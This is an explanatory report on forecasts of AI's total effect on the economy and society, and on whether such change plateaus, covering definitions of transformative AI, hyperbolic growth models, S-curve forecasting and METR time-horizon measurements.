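# Forecasts of AI's total effect on society, and whether such transformations plateau

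## What these forecasts claim and what a plateau would mean

Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have tried for a decade or more to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change society as a whole, rather than one trade or product. Some expect a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Others expect something closer to the boost from electricity or computers, which would spread through the economy over some decades and then fade. People would be richer, but their incomes would again grow at the old pace.

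The larger claim has gained considerable support among economists. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the list was nearing 2,000 names two days later. The statement uses the words "may" and "could", so even an economist who gives such a transformation a one-in-twenty chance can sign it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who puts AI's near-term effect on growth close to zero, joined the call.

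### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted a term for AI with effects this large, whether or not it resembled a human mind.

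Because that definition leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three alternative tests. AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work that human scientists do to develop a technology, and that technology then drove such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or those that accounted for more than half of world wages that year. Finally, it would qualify if surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI became the main driver of the transition.

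Unlike the definition it is meant to sharpen, the jobs test concerns what a system can do, so a system could pass it even if most employers did not use it. Karnofsky grants that neither the test nor the definition strictly implies the other. Capability tests like this one also need a dated list of tasks. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out that people have probably already automated more than 80% of what workers did in 1800 and taken up other work along the way. Karnofsky's test meets this need by fixing the list at 2016.

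Readers tended to underestimate the size of the change Karnofsky had in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history, and the shift after the first industrial revolution was far larger than any around the Black Death, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

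*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) splits the term into levels to try to clear up the confusion. All the levels require "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

| Level | What the change must be | Historical comparison |
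| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mostly within one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to reach most important aspects of life; a pervasive rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Broad and irreversible, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and wellbeing, or to reverse trends that had looked permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

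Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the bottom row, and this report uses the term in his sense from here on. The middle row describes what economists call a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy and which prompts further inventions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not claim that AI must move from one level to the next. Nuclear weapons changed warfare but did not directly lead to anything broader, and a radical change might also arrive without a smaller one first as a warning.

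The levels include no numbers or dates, so two careful people could disagree for decades about which level the same economy belongs in. The definitions also refer to a technology's "potential" to cause change, so someone can assign AI to a level long before it has caused any.

Economists have preferred to define transformative AI by a threshold they can check. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* cites a definition used by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there: AI that drives gross world product, the world's total economic output, to grow by about 20–30% a year. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a lower threshold. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the definition, AI is transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical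 average. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and RAND describes its growth as the residual after accounting for extra hours of work and extra capital. Where TFP has grown by 1% a year, AI would have to raise that rate to at least 3–5%. An economy could exceed this threshold and still grow far more slowly than Cotra's definition requires.

Both economic definitions omit whatever happens outside measured output. A surveillance state that no opposition could remove might meet Karnofsky's definition without affecting growth. Gross domestic product (GDP) also misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personal services, according to work by Coyle and Poquiz that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Neither threshold requires the change to last, so three years of 30% growth followed by a return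 to normal would qualify.

### Four links from AI to society

A forecast of AI's effect on society has to cover four stages: capability (what a system can do when tested), diffusion (its spread through firms, households and institutions), output (what the economy produces) and wider social change (how people live, work and govern themselves). Evidence about one stage settles little about the next. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* treats capability, adoption and actual impact as separate questions for much the same reason.

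The usual error at the capability link is to mistake a test score for a skill. Developers can tune a model to a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), and performance on tidy problems may not predict performance on messy work. Forecasters can also make the opposite error by focusing on what systems do badly, when users pick the tasks that systems do well.

Estimates of current AI adoption vary widely, depending on who is surveyed and how frequent the use must be to count. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares two surveys of firms. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% used AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. The Census sample represents American firms in general, very few of which are large corporations, while McKinsey's respondents come heavily from large ones.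 Among American workers, half told the pollster Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13% used it daily. A forecast that extrapolates from the wrong one of these figures starts with an error, whatever it assumes about the future.

AI use then has to raise output. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept the strong claim about capability and think a capability explosion has already begun, but they still regard economic growth above 10% a year as extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They think such growth requires several conditions to hold at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and buyers for the extra output. The research that Agrawal and colleagues introduce gives examples of possible delays: laboratory experiments that take time, regulators who must approve the results, and managers whose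 workflows have no place for a sudden supply of expert problem-solving.

Societies usually change in other ways as they grow richer, but output can also rise while laws, schools and households stay much the same. Society can also change for reasons unrelated to output, as it did when nuclear weapons altered relations between great powers.

Modest doubts about each link compound. A forecaster who is 80% confident in each of the four links, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only 41% confident in the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

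### Four things that can level off

A plateau is the levelling off of a trend, and each link has its own trend. AI systems might stop improving. Adoption might saturate once everyone who wants the technology is using it. Economic growth might return to its old rate, with output at a higher level. Institutions and daily life might stop changing. People who predict that "AI will plateau" often don't say which of these they mean, and the four don't have to happen at the same time.

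Suppose an engineer invents a machine, the mender, that repairs broken household and workshop goods. It improves quickly for ten years, until it can fix 95 of every 100 faults, and then its capability plateaus. At that point only a fifth of workshops own one. Ownership climbs to 90% over the next fifteen years, and adoption levels off in year 25 because every workshop that wants a mender has one. While menders spread, they raise national growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. Growth then falls back to 2%, leaving output nearly 8% higher than it would have been without them. Society is still changing at that point. Households buy fewer new things, shops that sold them close, courts decide who is liable when a mended heater catches fire, and town centres keep changing until about year 50.

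The machine had stopped improving by year 10, but nearly all of its effect came later.

Small changes to the story alter the order. If the government licenses only a fifth of workshops to own a mender, adoption stops in year 10 while engineers keep improving the machine for decades. If laboratories use menders to build and maintain instruments that make every later discovery cheaper, growth can stay above 2% long after the last workshop has bought one. If menders work only in mines and power stations, output may keep rising while families notice only higher pay.

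### The arithmetic of growth

People judge growth rates badly by intuition because the rates compound. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working back to the rate. For output to multiply by R in T years, it must grow by R^(1/T) − 1 a year. Doubling in 15 years therefore requires annual growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7%, and a tenfold rise requires 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6%.

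| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

Advanced economies now grow at about 2% a year, so a rate between 4% and 5% would be a very large increase. If growth stays at 2% for the first five of the fifteen years, it would have to average 6.1% a year over the remaining ten to reach the same doubling.

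The last row shows what writers on AI call explosive growth, about ten times today's rates. China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea have all had double-digit growth, as a contributor to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a published debate on the subject, points out. But those economies were catching up and could borrow methods that richer countries had already worked out, which the world economy as a whole could not do.

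Society could also change profoundly without any acceleration of growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites a remark by the historian Ian Morris that another century of growth at the world's historical average of 3.5% a year would make the economy about 30 times larger, and that nobody could reach that size by scaling up present methods.

### Level effects and growth effects

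A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. For example, three economies each start with an output of 100. One keeps growing at 2% a year. The other two adopt a new technology and grow at 4% a year for ten years, after which one returns to 2% and the other stays at 4%.

| Year | No new technology | Level effect | Growth effect |
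| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 148 | 148 |
| 30 | 181 | 220 | 324 |
| 50 | 269 | 327 | 711 |

On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line, the level effect ends as a line parallel to the old path and 21% above it. The growth effect is a steeper line that keeps rising further above the old path. The two are identical for the first ten years, so nobody could tell the economies apart from that decade's output figures alone. This is the main difficulty in forecasting whether AI's effect will last. Telling them apart earlier requires some explanation of why growth rose.

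Baily and colleagues argue that most innovations raise growth only while adoption spreads, but that two kinds are exceptions. A general-purpose technology keeps improving and prompting new inventions, so adoption starts again with each round. An "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, makes research more efficient. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) is both, and they expect it to raise productivity growth, though they see a wide range of plausible sizes and timings for the increase.

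They caution that computing and earlier forms of AI have already contributed to the recent growth trend, and that this contribution may be waning. Generative AI might then have to contribute a great deal just to keep growth at its current rate. A flat growth rate would look like failure, even though the rate would have fallen without AI.

How long an effect lasts is separate from how large it is. If incomes grow 16.6% a year for fifteen years and then return to 2% growth, that is a level effect, even though people end the fifteen years ten times richer. A permanent rise in annual growth from 2% to 2.1% is a growth effect, but it adds only about 5% to incomes after fifty years. Forecasts of transformation and of an eventual plateau in the growth rate may therefore both be right.

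### How far apart the forecasts stand

Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, compares forecasts from the two ends of the range. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions are met. Over fifteen years, an extra 0.1 points a year would leave output about 1.5% higher than otherwise, while 20% annual growth would multiply output by about fifteen.

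Part of that gap comes from different assumptions about AI's capabilities and diffusion, rather than about how economies grow. The 20% figure in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* is for a model economy where AI has already automated 30% of all economically useful tasks. Acemoglu's figure covers a few years in which he expects nothing close to that much automation.

Researchers have studied the disagreement in many ways. Some extrapolate trends in world output over thousands of years, or in AI test results over the last few. Growth theorists build model economies and work out when automation speeds up growth. Others estimate the likely savings on each task and add them up. Surveys, forecasting panels, bets and market prices gather what informed people expect, and scenario writers describe a changed society year by year. Economic historians have measured how much steam, electricity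 and computers contributed to growth, and how long that took. Other evidence comes from case histories of technologies that stalled or exceeded their forecasts, the scored record of earlier predictions, and the first measurements of what AI has changed so far. These kinds of evidence cover different steps between AI capability and social change. Trends in test results bear only on capability, and growth models usually take capability as given. The historical cases extend to social change but concern other technologies.

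## Extrapolating thousands of years of economic growth

Some forecasters predict a transformation from past economic growth alone, without using any information about AI. World output barely grew for most of history, then grew faster, and after about 1800 grew much faster. Open Philanthropy roughly estimates that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If this pattern continues, growth will reach 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, within a few decades.

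More recent history suggests a much less dramatic future. Output per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and world population growth is slowing. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats the long-run and recent patterns as the basis for two kinds of forecast. An inside view starts from the details of the present case and suggests that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. An outside view ignores those details and relies on how growth rates have changed in the past. Roodman thinks a forecaster should consult both.

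### How a growth curve reaches infinity

Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy becomes. Suppose instead that the rate rises with output, Y:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The left side is the output added per year, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. If b is 0, growth is exponential. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the economy doubles in size. If b is 0.5, it rises by 41% each time.

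The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the growth rate itself. Because g = aY^b, a 1% rise in output raises g by b%. Output is growing at the rate g, so g must be growing at the rate b × g, which means dg/dt = bg². The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, therefore falls by exactly b every year:

1/g = 1/g₀ − bt

Here g₀ is the starting growth rate and t is the number of years since the start. The growth rate becomes infinite when the right side reaches zero, at t = 1/(b × g₀). With 3% growth and b = 0.5, this takes 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Before then, output is Y₀(1 − bg₀t)^(−1/b), where Y₀ is output at the start.

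| Years from start | Growth rate | Output (start = 1) | Output if growth stays at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 12% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 30% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 65 | 120% | 1,600 | 7.0 |

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The date when output becomes infinite, called the singularity, depends heavily on b. With the same 3% starting growth rate, it is 33 years away if b is 1 and 333 years away if b is 0.1. When b is 0.5, each doubling of output takes 29% of the time remaining, so output doubles endlessly before a fixed date. Doubling times therefore fall in a straight line towards zero. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, shows historical doubling times falling in roughly this way, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century.

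Nobody expects infinite output, so the equation has to fail at some point before that date. It doesn't help predict when, because growth in the equation never levels off while b stays above zero, so a plateau has to come from something it omits.

### A forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

One hyperbolic forecast is old enough to check. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had b very close to 1. It put population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite, which they dated to Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

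They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most species because animals compete for food and space. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment. The table compares their curve with United Nations population estimates, the last of which is a projection.

| Mid-year | 1960 curve (billions) | World population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
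| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The curve predicted world population well for over thirty years. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the 2026 date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, population and the curve diverged around 2000.

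Population had begun growing more slowly than the curve well before then. Between 1975 and 1990 the curve rose by 2.3% a year and actual population by less than 2%, so population was still above the curve, but the gap was shrinking. Someone who compared only the totals would have counted the forecast as a success for about twenty years after growth had become too slow to match it.

The date was also less certain than the stated margin of five and a half years implied. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a small change to the exponent gives a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 and still fits reasonably well. The margin also allowed only for errors in fitting the curve, not for the possibility that population would stop following it, which is what happened.

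### Why the acceleration stopped

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of the acceleration. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a tool or a field. If each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, a larger population improves its technology faster. Kremer assumed that for most of history, better technology raised output, which supported more people until income per person fell back to subsistence. Population therefore grew about as fast as technology, and technology grew faster when there were more people. A population growth rate proportional to population corresponds to the equation above with b = 1.

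Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years and tested whether the growth rate between successive dates depended on population. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate of b, using data up to 1960, was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

This feedback requires extra output to lead to more people, but in the demographic transition, families began having fewer children as they became richer. Open Philanthropy dates this change to about 1880. It came later in much of the world. Average fertility worldwide fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology increased the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

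After the transition, a richer society could still accumulate machines and ideas, but its wealth no longer led to more people. New ideas also became harder to find. Open Philanthropy argues that growth settled at a steady rate because the number of researchers rose fast enough to offset this difficulty. This steady rate may be temporary. The same theory predicts that growth in income per person will fall if the number of researchers rises more slowly as population growth falls.

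The demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating, but it explains less well why growth then stayed so steady. Roodman notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. A defender of the theory can reply that researchers became a larger share of the population and that Americans also use ideas from abroad. Roodman objects that standard growth models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. He therefore thinks the last two centuries might be a pause in a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

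### Random shocks and separate growth modes

Kremer's statistics treat each error as affecting only the period in which it occurred. But an epidemic that delayed the invention of the wheel would have slowed growth in later periods too. Roodman built a model that allows for such lasting effects. In it, the growth rate at each moment is sY^b + δ plus a random shock. The constant s corresponds to a in the earlier equation, and δ covers steady losses, such as machines wearing out, or steady gains from outside. Because each shock changes Y, it also changes all later growth.

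Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and obtained b = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most historical observations fell close to the middle of the range the model predicted for them. In projections from 2019 output, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, and the probability that it never would was about 10^−69. That probability assumes the model is correct. Like the 1960 margin of error, it leaves out nearly all the real doubt, which is about whether the equation will continue to hold.

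If we ignore the shocks and the δ term, a rough calculation with b = 0.55 shows that world output would have had to be growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, in 2019 to reach infinity 28 years later, in 2047. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of less than 4% a year. To meet the 2047 date, growth would have to rise to the model's curve as well as accelerate along it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has been far below the long-run trend.

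Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally either. One of his readings is that output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI. Another is that it may collapse. In a version of the model where economic activity affects natural resources, he finds that [explosion can turn into implosion]. On both readings, the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it appear.

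*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same long record well using three periods of exponential growth, called hunting, farming and industry, instead of a hyperbola. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, revised the prehistoric population figures in a series of world output by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, extending the record to two million years. World output multiplied a few hundred times in each period, and grew about a hundred times faster in each than in the one before.

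The present growth mode doubles output about every 15 years, so a mode 100 times faster would double it in about 55 days. Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" that such a mode could appear within a century. The evidence is weak because three modes provide only two jumps from which to predict the next. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years for the new doubling time.

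The steady growth of the last century needs explaining if growth follows a hyperbola, but it fits Hanson's model of successive modes, in which the growth rate normally stays steady and occasionally jumps. In that model, a long steady period is no evidence for or against another jump. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues that the great break already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see so profound a change come so quickly.

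### Is there a long acceleration to extrapolate?

All these fits rely on figures for periods when nobody counted the world's population or measured its output. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable because they combine guesses about population with guesses about income per person.

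Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates of population change based on the number of radiocarbon-dated finds. Many of the regional series show a sharp burst of growth, which archaeologists often attribute to intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's kind of equation to population data up to 1700, leaving out the industrial takeoff, he got a range for b of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes the value for plain exponential growth, zero.

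He concludes that growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. He finds such a transition plausible because farming societies grew largely by clearing land and spreading better crops and animals, while industrial ones had fossil fuels and organised research. If he is right, further increases in scale would not necessarily accelerate growth, which could remain at its industrial rate for a very long time.

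The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Garfinkel that the ancient data are poor but considered this less important. He argued that discarding bad data removes evidence against a smooth acceleration as well as evidence for it, so the choice depends on which explanation was more plausible initially. Christiano preferred a continuous, noisy acceleration because a series of separate growth modes has more adjustable parameters and fits the centuries after 1500 badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over several centuries need not look like a neat switch between two exponentials. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the population growth after 1500.

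In one of Christiano's calculations, the evidence that growth accelerated depends on the population estimate for year 1. If population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, which he thinks is far too much. In that case, growth must have accelerated at some point between the arrival of farming and that of industry. But if the estimate for year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which is believable without any acceleration.

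Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, although any value above zero produces an infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. His range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes Kremer's 1.22 but only narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55, so the data up to 1700 can't do much to distinguish slow hyperbolic growth from growth that isn't hyperbolic. Roodman conceded in turn that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, because his model, when fitted only to data up to 1700, gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820.

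Their forecasts differ less than their accounts of history. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps in the growth rate would, on their own, suggest a better-than-even chance of at least one more, though a lower chance than the hyperbola implies. Asked whether historical extrapolation supports an imminent takeoff, Christiano's answer was "maybe, maybe not", which he considered a real change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The evidence is good enough that no one should dismiss another acceleration as absurd, but much too weak to support a date such as 2047.

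### How AI might restore the missing link

The argument that AI could accelerate growth starts from the demographic explanation. Before the demographic transition, more output led to more people, who had more ideas. If AI systems could do people's work in both production and research, a society could spend extra output on building more of them. Open Philanthropy expects the old feedback would then resume, with AI systems in place of the extra people. It could also run faster, because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker, while a company can copy a trained system as soon as it has the computers to run it.

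The historical record can't show whether AI will be able to replace researchers, because no past society had machines that could. It could at most show that growth accelerates when output feeds back into the supply of ideas, and Garfinkel's criticism weakens even that. If early societies grew mainly by clearing land and spreading crops, their history is weak evidence of how having more inventors affects growth.

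Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find the argument persuasive even if Kremer's account of history is wrong. They rely mainly on growth models in which AI lets investment increase the supply of labour, and they give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Open Philanthropy employed Roodman and helped fund their work, so their agreement with Roodman and with Open Philanthropy's report is not fully independent support.

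## Reading AI capability trends before the curve bends

Whether AI could take over researchers' work depends on its capabilities, which forecasters usually estimate by extending a trend in test results. Some of these trends have been exponential for years. They can't all stay exponential forever, but the results so far give little information about when they will slow down.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

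An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The usual form is the logistic curve:

dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

Here y is the growing quantity, k is its initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where y is half of L. After that, growth slows towards zero as the bracket shrinks.

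Suppose two quantities start at 1 and have the same k of 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 129 | 148 |
| 15 | 95 | 644 | 1,808 |

In year 4 the two curves differ by about 6%, so a 10% measurement error would hide the difference. By year 10 the higher curve is more than double the lower one. The lower curve reaches its midpoint in year 9 and the higher one in year 14, so a ceiling ten times as high delays the slowdown by less than five years.

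*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about whatever will eventually slow it. Three perfectly accurate measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling, but only if the growth really is logistic. The paper gives the example of a quantity that grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows. Before that point, even unlimited perfect measurements would look the same whatever the ceiling.

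A program that fits an S-curve to data will produce a ceiling even if the data haven't started to bend. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this bias worse. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports that a logistic curve fitted only to early and middle observations still has an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings.

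This error can persist for decades. Sandberg and colleagues recount that since the 1950s analysts have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, while production kept rising. A COVID-19 forecast made the same error but failed much faster. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper forecast a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

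These failures are not evidence that a trend will continue indefinitely. Someone who extends an exponential also makes an assumption about the ceiling, namely that it lies well beyond the forecast period.

### When one S-curve follows another

A trend can outlast the technology that started it. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Ayres argued that forecasters should look at the "envelope", a curve drawn along the tops of successive technologies' S-curves. As each technology approaches its limits, another with higher limits takes over.

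Transistors are the standard example. Engineers replaced germanium with silicon and separate components with integrated circuits, then went through many generations of manufacturing process. The result was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which held for more than 50 years according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

The higher curve in the table reaches its midpoint 4.6 years after the lower one, and that midpoint is ten times as high. If engineers keep finding successors that raise the ceiling tenfold every 4.6 years, the midpoints lie on an exponential envelope with the same growth rate of 0.5. If each successor takes twice as long to arrive, the long-run growth rate halves, even though each curve is as steep as before.

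Sometimes no successor arrives. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) notes that coal costs about the same as in 1890 after adjusting for inflation, while electricity from nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. An envelope also can't rise past the maximum of the measure, such as a test score of 100%. People usually draw envelopes in hindsight, for technologies that had successors, so a collection of impressive examples is weak evidence of how often successors arrive.

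### How well technology trends have predicted

Researchers can test extrapolation by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data up to some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) hindcasts the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer.

Researchers compared six rules for forecasting the cost of technologies. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but only by a small margin, because production usually grew exponentially, which makes the two laws predict nearly the same costs. A rule that combined them fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the researchers dropped it. *How well do experience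 curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that errors from the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is little reason for extra confidence.

In the 2013 tests, the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecast. For example, using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected household solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so the top of the range was more than 27 times the bottom, compared with four times for 2020.

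Farmer and Lafond explain why errors grow this way. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, so each year's surprise permanently shifts the path. In the simplest version, the squared error of a forecast h years ahead, based on m past annual changes, grows in proportion to

h + h²/m

The first term comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from misjudging the trend at the start, and it shrinks with a longer record.

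Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year over a 38-year record, with typical annual fluctuations of 0.24 on the natural-log scale. By this formula, a 20-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 11 if based on five annual changes, and about 5 if based on sixteen. Actual errors across the technologies were somewhat larger than the simple model predicts, because good and bad years tended to cluster. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 11 is still useful, because costs that fall by 39% a year fall about 22,000-fold over 20 years.

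Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, and tested the method on the remaining 53. Their results therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster can't know beforehand which ones will. Faster-improving technologies also had larger fluctuations, and there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

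This record supports extending a steady trend for a few years and giving a wide range for any forecast beyond that. It is weaker support for extrapolating AI capability, because these tests concerned costs, which have an obvious unit, while AI researchers have had to construct a unit for capability.

### AI capability in 2026

The most widely used unit comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrived at it. METR paid software engineers to attempt 228 tasks, usually about four attempts per task, and recorded the average time of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. It then ran each AI on the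 same tasks several times and fitted this curve to the results:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the AI's ability, and b is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes, the task length at which p is one half.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for its o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for its GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months.

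The last measurement, for Opus 4.6, is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and too few remained to show where it would fail. Moving that one value within its interval changes the average doubling time since GPT-4 from 5.6 months to 3.5. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

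METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks but models were weaker on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

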